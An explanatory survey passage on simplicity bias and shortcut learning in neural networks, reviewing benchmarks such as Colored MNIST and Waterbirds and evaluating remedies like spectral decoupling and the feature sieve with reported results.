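# Training methods that counteract simplicity bias and make networks learn diverse features

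## Simplicity bias and what a remedy has to change

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore more complex ones. A feature is any property of the input that a model can compute and use for its prediction, such as the outline of a cow in a photograph, the texture of its hide or the grass behind it. Many researchers credit this bias with much of the success of large networks, which could fit almost any pattern but mostly learn simple ones that generalize to new data. Real training sets usually contain several features that predict the label, and the bias becomes a problem when the simplest of them is not the one that people meant the network to learn.

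*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to go by location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes were elsewhere. Location was a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it predicted the label in training but not after the data changed. Shape was the core feature, which keeps predicting the label because the task is to recognize shapes.

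A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it is later used on, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD). An ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut, because it comes from the same pool as the training set and the shortcut works there too. Geirhos and colleagues mention a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

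Standard training does nothing to prevent this. It picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

and its usual name is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every rule that gets the training labels right has a low average loss, whether it uses shape or location, and the training data alone cannot settle which rule people intended. The architecture and the optimiser decide which one the network ends up with. Simplicity bias is a regularity in how that decision falls.

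### What makes a feature simple

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) proposed a testable definition of a feature's simplicity. They count the fewest linear pieces that a decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's answer flips, needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. If the feature is a single number, with all positive examples above zero and all negative ones below, one cut is enough. If the two classes alternate in $k$ bands along the line, the boundary needs $k-1$ cuts, so a five-band feature needs four. Nobody can do this count for a photograph, so for images Shah and colleagues treat handwritten digits as simple and pictures of objects as complex.

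Simplicity has other definitions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) lists earlier measures, such as how much a network depends on a low-dimensional projection of its input, and proposes one based on frequency. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) points to interaction order, the number of inputs an effect involves at once, and says that transformers typically learn low-order effects before high-order ones.

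*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the bias in terms of description length. In its theory, a learner minimizes the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model and one of the labels given the model. More training data can move a network from a shortcut to a complex feature, but only when the better fit shortens the description of the labels by more than the added complexity lengthens the description of the model. This would imply that a network never abandons a shortcut that predicts every training label, however much data it is trained on, because no other feature can fit the labels better.

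### Networks that ignored half of the image

Shah and colleagues built such a case with their MNIST-CIFAR dataset, where each image stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit is always a 0 and the photograph shows a car, and in the other the digit is a 1 and the photograph shows a truck. Either half is nearly enough by itself to identify the class. A network they trained on the photographs alone told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

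They randomised one feature at a time to find out which half of the image a trained network used. For example, they replaced the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from the whole set, so that it carried no information about the class, and left the photograph unchanged. They then measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for random guessing between two equally common classes. If the AUC stays the same, the network can do without the randomised feature, whereas a drop to 0.5 means the network relied on that feature alone.

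Four standard image networks gave the same result. Randomising the photographs left the AUC at 1.00, while randomising the digits reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.54. The pattern held for three pairings of digits and objects. The logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, also stayed essentially the same when the photographs changed, so the networks did not use the photographs even as weak evidence.

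In their experiments on synthetic data, a network with 2,000 hidden units, given one linear feature and 249 complex ones, used only the linear feature. In another dataset, the linear feature could support only 95% accuracy, while each seven-band feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature and reached only about 95% on the test set. Networks of the same size reached 100% once the researchers removed that feature, so the bias lowered accuracy even without a distribution shift.

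Shah and colleagues found that changing the optimiser or activation function did not reduce simplicity bias, nor did adding dropout or weight decay. Ensembling up to ten independently trained networks did not help when one noisy simple feature stood out, because every network relied on that feature and made the same mistakes. Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs perturbed to fool it, improved robustness somewhat because the model combined several simple features, but it still did not use the complex ones. Starting from weights that already encoded the complex features helped partially, since the network sometimes kept some of its reliance on them.

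These are constructed cases, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds widely. In MNIST-CIFAR the digit always indicates the correct label. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested an easy feature that is occasionally wrong. They tinted handwritten digits so that in 99% of the training images each digit had its own colour. A network trained to name the digit then scored 50.3% on a test set in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, the correlation did almost no harm (99.97% against 100%). This suggests that a correlation does damage when the misleading attribute is the easier one to learn. A network that used only colour to name the digit would have scored about 10%, so this one relied on colour heavily but not entirely, whereas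 networks trained on the stacked images relied entirely on the easy feature.

### Why the first feature leaves little gradient for the next

Once a network classifies an example correctly using a simple feature, the loss provides little gradient for learning a complex one. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a logit $f(x)$, the usual classification loss is $\log(1+e^{-y f(x)})$, and the size of its slope with respect to the logit is $1/(1+e^{y f(x)})$. At the start of training, the logit is near zero, so the slope is about 0.5 for every example. Once the simple feature has raised $y f(x)$ to 5, the slope is below 0.007. This slope multiplies each example's contribution to every weight update, so the complex feature has to be learned from a signal about 75 times weaker than the one the simple feature started with. The effect is called gradient starvation, and Pezeshki and colleagues (2020)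 analyze it formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Examples on which the simple feature is wrong keep their gradient, which is why a few of them can matter so much. Nam and colleagues found that the loss on such examples rose at first and began to fall only after the loss on all the others was close to zero.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for a two-layer network. The label is the XOR of two binary inputs (whether they differ), and a third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label on most examples. During training, the shortcut feature grows exponentially fast and then suppresses the XOR feature. Accuracy on examples where the shortcut is misleading therefore tends to zero, even with enough data for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires the share of misleading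 examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a fixed share, the network learned XOR later in training but also kept the shortcut.

### The test sets that recur

Work on remedies returns again and again to a handful of image datasets.

- Colored MNIST, from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, asks whether a digit is below 5 or not, and colours it red or green so that the colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images.
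- The four-block collages of Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, put a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and an object photograph into one image, all four predictive in training, and come with four test sets that each randomise every block but one.
- CelebA hair colour asks whether a celebrity is blond or dark-haired, with gender as the shortcut, since blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.
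- Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assembled, pastes waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land that usually match the bird, with just 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images.
- Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), which Nam and colleagues introduced as Biased Action Recognition, shows six actions in their typical places for training, such as climbing on a rock wall, and in other places for evaluation.

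The datasets do not all test the same thing. Arjovsky and colleagues flip a quarter of the Colored MNIST labels at random, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, and in training colour is both easier to learn and more accurate. Standard training scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, but relying on colour gives a lower training loss than relying on shape, so simplicity bias is at most part of the explanation. Nam and colleagues used a ten-colour version, which is a different task, and its scores are not comparable with these.

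In Waterbirds, three of the species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes. BAR has only 1,941 training and 654 evaluation images, and Teney and colleagues observe that the same pictures and labels could equally be used for a place-recognition task.

Worst-group accuracy is the informative metric for Waterbirds and CelebA. The label and the shortcut together divide the images into four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, usually one where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in 2019, standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

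### Learning other features or reweighting examples

Sagawa and colleagues used the groups for training as well as for testing. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group $g$ currently fares worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \max_{g}\, \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. Together with strong weight decay this brought worst-group accuracy to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. The price is that somebody must know the shortcut in advance and label every training example for it.

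Nam and colleagues do without the labels by training two networks together. They make the first as biased as possible and train the second with more weight on the examples that are hard for the first. Both approaches change how much each example counts, so they need training examples that contradict the shortcut. MNIST-CIFAR has no such examples, so the digit predicts the class perfectly however the images are weighted.

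Methods that target simplicity bias itself try to change which features the network learns, without group labels and in some cases without a single counterexample. Some add a penalty to the loss to limit the network's confidence, because high confidence shuts off the gradient; Pezeshki and colleagues penalize the size of the logits. Others erase easily computed features from the network's internal representation, so that the final prediction has to draw on something else. A method can also change the weights, by removing what a trained network has learned and training it again. Another approach is to train an ensemble and reward its members for differing from one another, as Teney and colleagues do with up to 96 classifiers. Someone then has to choose among the members, using information that the training set does not contain. Finally, changing the training examples, or how often each appears,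 can give more weight to features that the network would otherwise learn late or not at all.

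## Spectral decoupling: a penalty on the size of the outputs

Gradient starvation sets in when a network grows more and more confident on the strength of a feature it has already learned. Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Starvation*, makes that confidence costly. It drops weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of a network's parameters, and penalises the size of the logits instead. For training examples with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and logits $\hat{y}_i$, the loss becomes

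$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i \hat{y}_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat{y}_i^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The change takes one extra line of code and almost no computation.

Intuitively, a network can lower its loss on an example by relying more on a feature it already uses or by learning another one. Relying more on the same feature also raises the logits of every other example that shares it, including those the network already gets right, and this increases the penalty for each of them. A new feature can help the examples that still need it without making the network overconfident on the rest.

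*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) had already tried this penalty, under the name "logit squeezing", as a way to make classifiers harder to fool. Pezeshki and colleagues added a mathematical argument that it stops strong features from suppressing weak ones.

### How the penalty removes the coupling

The argument starts from a simplification. In an extremely wide network the parameters barely move during training, so the logits are nearly a linear function of them:

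$$\hat{y} = \Phi_0\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the change in the parameters since the start of training, and row $i$ of the matrix $\Phi_0$ holds the derivatives of the $i$-th logit with respect to every parameter. After multiplying each row by its label (the diagonal matrix $Y$ does this), one can split the result by singular value decomposition:

$$Y\Phi_0 = U S V^\top.$$

Each row of $V^\top$ is a direction in parameter space, and the theory calls these directions features. The singular value $s_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $U$ lists how much weight the feature has in each example. The network's response to the feature is $z_j = s_j (V^\top\theta)_j$. A feature in this sense need not correspond to a single property such as colour or shape.

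The next step gives every example a variable $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, known as a dual variable. At the optimum it equals the size of the loss's slope on that example, $1/(1+e^{y_i\hat{y}_i})$. Dual variables are useful because of the identity

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) = \max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\left[H(\alpha) - \alpha m\right],$$

where $H$ is the binary entropy. The right-hand side is linear in $m$, and therefore in the parameters, so one can solve for the best $\theta$ exactly. With weight decay the solution is $\theta = \frac{1}{\lambda}\Phi_0^\top Y\alpha$, a sum over the training examples weighted by their $\alpha_i$. Only $\alpha$ then remains to be found, and gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes it according to

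$$\dot{\alpha} = \eta\left(\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,U S^2 U^\top \alpha\right).$$

The features interfere with one another through the matrix $US^2U^\top$. Its off-diagonal entries tie each example's $\alpha_i$ to those of the examples that share features with it. The squared strengths weight these ties, so the strongest feature dominates them. For two weakly coupled features, Pezeshki and colleagues prove that making the stronger one stronger still lowers the network's final response to the weaker one:

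$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0 \quad\text{when } s_1^2 > s_2^2.$$

This inequality is their formal definition of gradient starvation.

Spectral decoupling changes the second term of the equation for $\alpha$. Weight decay charges every direction in parameter space at the same rate. The squared size of the logits equals $\lVert SV^\top\theta\rVert^2$, so the new penalty charges each direction in proportion to its squared strength. Solving for $\theta$ again brings in a factor $S^{-2}$, which cancels the $S^2$:

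$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,U S^2 S^{-2} U^\top \alpha = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\alpha.$$

Each $\alpha_i$ now follows an equation of its own, whatever happens to the others.

The cancellation holds for any number of features and any amount of coupling, while the starvation theorem covers only two features with weak coupling. Both results assume infinite width and two classes, though the paper sketches an extension to more than two. The equations for $\alpha$ describe only where training ends, since gradient descent on the parameters can take a different path to the same solution. The experiments all use networks of finite width, to which the theory does not strictly apply.

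Decoupled features can still have unequal influence. Because the separate equations are identical, every $\alpha_i$ settles at the same value, and every example ends with the same margin $m = y\hat{y}$. The response to feature $j$ is then $m$ times the sum of column $j$ of $U$. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the theory with a two-example problem in which the column sums are 1.4 and 0.2. Under the penalty, strengthening the first feature no longer reduces the response to the second, but the response to the first is still seven times as large.

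Some later work uses the idea of starvation without the penalty. For example, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that in language models, common, easy words use up the training effort before the model learns the rare ones that carry the meaning. That argument is mainly about how often words occur, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues analyse features that compete to explain the same examples.

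### When a second feature still gets a gradient

A small calculation, which is not taken from any of the papers, shows when the penalty can be expected to help. Take $\lambda = 0.1$, so that the loss on one example with margin $m$ is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.05\,m^2.$$

The first term pushes the margin up with a force of $1/(1+e^m)$, and the penalty pushes it down with a force of $0.1m$. The two forces balance near $m = 1.63$, where each is about 0.163 and the network gives the right answer a probability of about 84%.

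If a simple feature alone brings every example to this margin, the slope of the loss is zero on every example. The gradient is then zero for every parameter, including any that might have learned to detect a second feature, so the penalty does nothing to make the network learn one. Without the penalty, the gradient would be small but not zero, because the loss keeps falling slightly as the margin grows.

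Now suppose that the simple feature points the wrong way on one example in ten. If the network uses only this feature, its best margin is about 1.24 on the nine ordinary examples and −1.24 on the exception, where the slope of the loss is still 0.90. The penalty changes where training ends, but it does not create the signal to learn a second feature, because the slope would be just as large without it. With the penalty, the loss is lowest when all ten examples have a margin of 1.63. If the only other feature is right on all ten, the network reaches that point by giving the shortcut no weight. Without the penalty, the network can keep a sizeable weight on the shortcut, as long as the other feature grows large enough to outweigh it on the exception. A real network can also memorise the exceptions, and the penalty does not rule this out.

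So the penalty should help when the shortcut fails on some of the training examples, but not when the shortcut is perfect. *Gradient Starvation* shows with a toy experiment that a shortcut can classify every training example correctly and still not be perfect in this sense. The training points form two interlocking crescents, shifted slightly so that a straight line just separates them. A standard network learned to rely almost entirely on horizontal position, and weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not change this. With the logit penalty, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Horizontal position is enough to classify every point correctly, but a straight boundary gives small margins to the points near it and large margins to the points far away. It cannot easily give them all the same margin, which probably explains why there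 was still some gradient for learning to use the second coordinate.

The four-block collages of Teney and colleagues come closer to a perfect shortcut, because the easy digit always agrees with the label. They trained 32 networks with the penalty and reported the best of the 32 on each test set. The best score was 99.1% when only the digit was informative, but 49.8% on the house numbers, 50.7% on the clothing and 49.9% on the object photographs, where guessing gives 50%. Thirty-two networks without the penalty did no worse. Networks of the same design reached between 68.7% and 89.7% on the harder blocks when the other blocks were random in training, so these blocks were learnable, but the penalty did not make the networks learn them in addition to the digit.

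### Shortcuts that sometimes fail

The best-known success of spectral decoupling is on Colored MNIST. Pezeshki and colleagues pooled the dataset's two training environments. Colour matched the label in 85% of the pooled images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test set and spectral decoupling 68.4%, while a network trained on greyscale images reached 73.0%. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across environments, scored 67.1%, but unlike spectral decoupling it requires environment labels for the training images.

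The experiment also shows how the penalty achieved this. With the digits blanked out and only the colour left, the standard and penalised networks both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to go by colour. But only the standard network was completely certain of its wrong answers. Colour had less weight in the penalised network, so shape could outweigh it when both were present. The penalised network would presumably still go by colour if the digit were hard to read.

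Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings of every method in this comparison by accuracy on the test environment, and they warn that this is not a valid procedure in general. Anyone who tuned the method on held-out images from the training environments would have rejected it, because the penalised network scored 70.0% on its own training images, while a network that simply followed colour would score about 85% on images like these. The search on test accuracy also led them to switch the penalty on only at step 450, which is about when standard training began to overfit. They take this as a hint that the settings might be found without test data, but it could at most fix the starting time, and the strength of the penalty would still need to be chosen.

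On CelebA hair colour, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This was close to the 81.2% of the two-network method of Nam and colleagues, and below the 87.8% that the paper lists for group DRO. However, the method was not the one that the theory describes most directly. Pezeshki and colleagues used the penalty

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \hat{y} - \gamma\rVert^2,$$

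which pulls the logits towards a target $\gamma$ instead of zero, and they tuned $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ separately for each class. That made four settings, which they chose for the best worst-group performance. One therefore still needs to know the groups in order to tune the method, even though the training loss does not use them. The target was 2.5 for the rarer class, blond hair, and 0.44 for the other. Since the worst group is blond men, some of the gain may come from making the network readier to answer "blond" and not from any new feature.

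Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, found the same dependence on tuning. They added a shortcut to 200,000 images of prostate tissue, half cancerous and half benign, by cutting small squares out of 25% of the benign images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had the cutouts and no benign image did. Networks trained with weight decay scored 75.2%, and those trained with spectral decoupling scored 83.7%. Control networks, trained on images that all had cutouts so that the squares carried no information, scored 87.5%.

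The simple penalty produced none of this improvement, although the training set had about 2,500 cancerous images on which the shortcut was wrong. Such exceptions may be necessary for the penalty to work, but evidently they are not sufficient. Only the version with four settings helped. The values of those settings came from an extensive search on the test set, and small changes to them removed much of the gain. Maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions looked much the same with and without the penalty.

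In all three experiments, someone who already knew the shortcut chose the settings that best countered it. The results show that a logit penalty can shift a network's reliance between features, but not that it will do so when the person choosing the settings hasn't discovered the shortcut.

Two further comparisons by Teney and colleagues found smaller effects. On Biased Activity Recognition, where the place an action usually happens is a shortcut for recognizing it, the penalty raised a network's average accuracy from 62.0% to 64.3%. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they tested on paintings after training on the other three styles. Accuracy was 84.46% with the penalty and 84.48% without it.

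### Scans from other hospitals

The cleanest evidence for the method comes from a study of changes in image appearance, with no planted shortcut. Pohjonen and colleagues trained networks to detect prostate cancer on tissue slides from Helsinki University Hospital. They used the simple penalty and chose its single setting on validation data. They tested the networks on four datasets, each further from the training data than the last. Spectral decoupling beat weight decay on all four, by 0.35, 1.0, 3.6 and 9.5 percentage points, with the largest gain on slides from a Dutch hospital.

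Much of that last gap seems to come from the dyes that laboratories use to stain tissue. When the researchers adjusted the colours of the Dutch slides to match those from Helsinki, the networks with weight decay improved by 7.5 points, but they still did worse than the penalised networks did without the adjustment. In tests with artificially altered slides, the penalty added up to 12.4 points on blurred images and up to 8.5 when the pink stain was fainter, but nothing when the purple stain was fainter. The networks had all trained on randomly varied images, a common practice that helped much more than the penalty when the variations included the change being tested. On heavily sharpened images, for example, it added almost 40 points and the penalty a further 4.6.

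A larger comparison gives less reason to choose the penalty for such work. *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) tested 30 algorithms, including spectral decoupling, on three tissue-classification tasks in 7,560 training runs. The study selected models on data from the training domains, so the test set did not influence selection. Two approaches consistently beat the others. One started from a network pretrained on 19 million unlabelled tissue images, and the other randomly varied the stain colours during training. Both otherwise used standard training. For a known source of variation like staining, exposing the network to that variation during training appears to work better than penalising its logits.

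Pohjonen and colleagues also tested a real shortcut, in detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays. One training set took its positive and negative cases from the same hospitals. The other also included more than 100,000 negative X-rays from a single centre in Spain, so a network could do well just by recognising where an image came from. They used the version of the penalty with four settings, tested the networks on images from other sources, and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. With the first training set, the penalised networks scored 0.812 and those with weight decay 0.778. With the second, the scores fell to 0.747 and 0.711.

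The penalty thus kept its advantage but did nothing to reduce the damage from the added images, and the researchers conclude that it failed to prevent shortcut learning. This result fits the calculation above, because every image from the added centre was negative and the shortcut therefore had no exceptions among them.

### Resistance to attack

Pezeshki and colleagues also present the method as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They attacked image classifiers with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss while keeping the total change below a limit. Accuracy under attack rose from 30.1% with standard training to 67.7% with spectral decoupling on CIFAR-10, and from 14.3% to 24.9% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. The researchers interpret the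 improvement under attack as a sign of a wider margin between the images and the decision boundary, which they attribute to the additional features.

However, a penalty on logits can also defeat this kind of attack without making the network more robust. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so it fails if it gets stuck at a local peak. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, showed this for logit squeezing, which penalises the same quantity as spectral decoupling. They found that logit squeezing creates many such peaks in the loss surface around an image. They then strengthened the attack with more and larger steps and many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10).

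| Accuracy under attack (Mosbach and colleagues) | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing looked better than adversarial training under the default attack, but it was barely better than no defence under the strongest one. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) agrees that logit squeezing seems mostly to hide the gradient, but reports a small improvement against attacks that do not use gradients.

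None of this directly refutes the CIFAR-10 result for spectral decoupling, because Mosbach and colleagues used a different network, added random noise to the training images and set the penalty at 0.25 rather than the 0.01 that Pezeshki and colleagues used. But any single attack gives only an upper limit on a network's robustness, since a better attack may succeed where the first failed. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty partly by accuracy under their own attack, which would favour a setting that hides the gradient as readily as one that widens the margin. The 67.7% figure is therefore weak evidence that the network learned more features. Attacking the same networks from many starting points, or randomising one feature at a time as Shah and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

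## Erasing easily computed features inside one network

A logit penalty limits how much confidence a network can draw from an easy feature, but leaves the feature available to every later layer. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) try to erase the feature from the early layers during training, so that the later layers have to use other features. They call the method the feature sieve, or SIFER, and assume that a network computes simple features in its first few layers, and that these features then spread through the rest of the network and crowd out complex ones.

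### How the feature sieve works

The sieve attaches a small auxiliary classifier $\mathcal{A}$ to an intermediate layer of the main network. Training then alternates between two steps.

1. **Identify.** The main network trains on the labels as usual, while the auxiliary classifier learns to predict the same labels from the intermediate layer. Its gradients stop at that layer, so it can use only what the main network already computes and does not encourage the network to compute more of it.
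2. **Erase.** After a fixed number of training batches, the procedure freezes the auxiliary classifier and updates only $\mathcal{M}_d$, the part of the main network below it, in a direction that makes the auxiliary classifier less able to tell the classes apart. Normal training then resumes until the next erasing step.

The erasing step minimises a forgetting loss, the cross-entropy between the auxiliary classifier's output and a uniform distribution over the $n$ classes:

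$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{M}_d(x)),\ \left[\tfrac{1}{n},\dots,\tfrac{1}{n}\right]\right) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the auxiliary classifier gives to class $c$. The slope of this loss with respect to the logit for class $c$ is $p_c - 1/n$, which is zero once every class is equally likely. Training the lower layers to make the auxiliary classifier wrong would not work as well. With two classes, a classifier that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right, and a later layer could simply reverse its answers.

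Fooling one frozen classifier does not prove that the feature is gone, because the lower layers may have moved it to a direction that this classifier does not use. This is a reason to alternate erasure with retraining the auxiliary classifier, which can then learn to detect the feature in its new direction.

Four settings control what the sieve removes. The auxiliary classifier's position determines how complex the features it uses can be and how many layers the forgetting loss can change. Its depth determines how much computation it can add, so a deeper classifier can detect features that the main network has only partly computed. The forgetting weight sets how strongly the forgetting loss changes the lower layers, and the interval sets how long both networks train between erasures. No single combination suited every dataset. In the experiments on photographs, the settings Tiwari and Shenoy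 selected by search included each of the three available positions at least once, forgetting weights from 3 to 75, and intervals from 30 to 70 batches.

*Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023) also attaches an auxiliary classifier to a network, but uses it to reweight training examples. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was better when the classifier read from any of the first three levels than when it read from the last, which fits the assumption that shortcuts appear in a network's early layers.

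### Erasing one feature without learning the other

Tiwari and Shenoy measured the decodability of features at a given layer of a trained network. They froze the network and trained a linear classifier to predict a feature's value from that layer's output. The feature's decodability is the classifier's accuracy on test images.

The MNIST-CIFAR images of Shah and colleagues stack a handwritten digit and a photograph of a car or truck. After standard training on these images, the digit dominated the higher layers. The photographed object was decodable to some extent in earlier layers but less so in later ones. With the sieve, the digit became less decodable in the early layers and the object more decodable in the higher ones. On CelebA, standard training made gender easier to decode than hair colour, and the sieve reversed this.

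The randomisation test gave less favourable results. Tiwari and Shenoy ran it on the stacked images and on a simple set of coloured digits, in which every 0 is red and every 1 is green. In both datasets, either feature alone is enough to identify the class.

| Test accuracy (Tiwari and Shenoy) | Easy feature randomised | Harder feature randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, standard training | 57.0% | 92.2% |
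| Coloured digits, feature sieve | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Stacked images, standard training | 58.1% | 100% |
| Stacked images, feature sieve | 62.4% | 48.9% |

On the coloured digits the sieve worked almost perfectly. The network used shape and kept its accuracy when the colours were random. On the stacked images, the network also stopped relying on the digit, since 48.9% is no better than guessing. But its accuracy with the digit randomised was only 62.4%, against 58.1% for standard training, and the standard deviation between runs of the sieve was 4.6 points. Shah and colleagues' network, trained on the photographs alone, had reached 95.4%. The sieved network stopped using a feature that classified every image correctly and learned very little from the photographs, so it would presumably do badly even on ordinary stacked images.

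The two datasets probably differ because a 0 is easy to tell from a 1 by shape, while cars and trucks are much harder to tell apart. The method itself may also be a problem, because the forgetting loss does not distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. The auxiliary classifier predicts the task label using any evidence available to it. Once the digit is erased, the best remaining evidence is the photograph, so the next erasing step will target that.

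Methods that name the feature to be removed have also had problems. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied methods that train a classifier to detect a labelled concept, such as the gender of a text's author, and then remove whatever it detects. They proved that such a classifier can also use features of the main task that correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Removal then damages the task features, leaves part of the concept in place, or does both. In their experiments, repeatedly projecting out the detected direction eventually reduced the main classifier to guessing. On most datasets, training the network against the detector, as the sieve does, left about as much of the concept as standard training did.

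### What decodability can and cannot measure

The decoding results and the randomisation test can disagree because a layer can contain decodable information about a feature even if the network's output does not depend on that information. For example, the early layers of the standard network on the stacked images contained information about the photograph that did not affect its output.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, found a similar gap on CelebA hair colour. A network trained with group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, yet a separate classifier could still recover gender from its internal features 92.5% of the time. When they froze the rest of the network and trained a new final layer on the original biased data, worst-group accuracy was 40.7%, about the same as for a network trained in the standard way (40.0%). They then added a penalty that pulls together the average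 representations of men and women with the same hair colour. This raised the worst-group accuracy with a new final layer to 64.1% and lowered the recovery of gender to 72.2%, which means that much of the gender information remained. Deng and colleagues point out that being able to recover gender does not show that the original classifier used it.

A network can also depend on a feature that explains little of the variance in its representation. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to compute an easy and a hard feature of the same input. It computed both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Analyses that treat variance as a sign of importance would almost miss the hard feature. A linear decoder is less prone to this error because it can read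 a direction in which the activity varies little, but it does not show which features drive the output. Randomising a feature in the input tests that more directly.

### The validation set chooses the feature

Tiwari and Shenoy also tested the sieve on photographs from datasets including BAR, CelebA and NICO. NICO contains photographs of animals, some in settings that appear only in the validation and test sets. For ImageNet-A, they trained the network on nine broad ImageNet classes and tested it on photographs that ImageNet models are known to misclassify.

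| Accuracy (Tiwari and Shenoy) | Standard training | Feature sieve |
|---|---|---|
| BAR, in-distribution validation | 35.3% | 65.8% |
| BAR, shifted validation | 51.9% | 72.1% |
| CelebA hair colour, average over groups | 70.3% | 89.0% |
| CelebA hair colour, images that contradict the shortcut | 52.5% | 88.0% |
| NICO | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 24.9% | 40.0% |

The two BAR results differ in the images used to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. BAR has no validation set of its own. For in-distribution validation, Tiwari and Shenoy set aside a fifth of the training images, in which the usual places still indicate the action. For shifted validation, they used a fifth of the test images, about 130, in which the places are unusual. The result was 6.3 points higher with shifted validation, because it allowed them to choose settings that produce a network that performs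 well under the shift.

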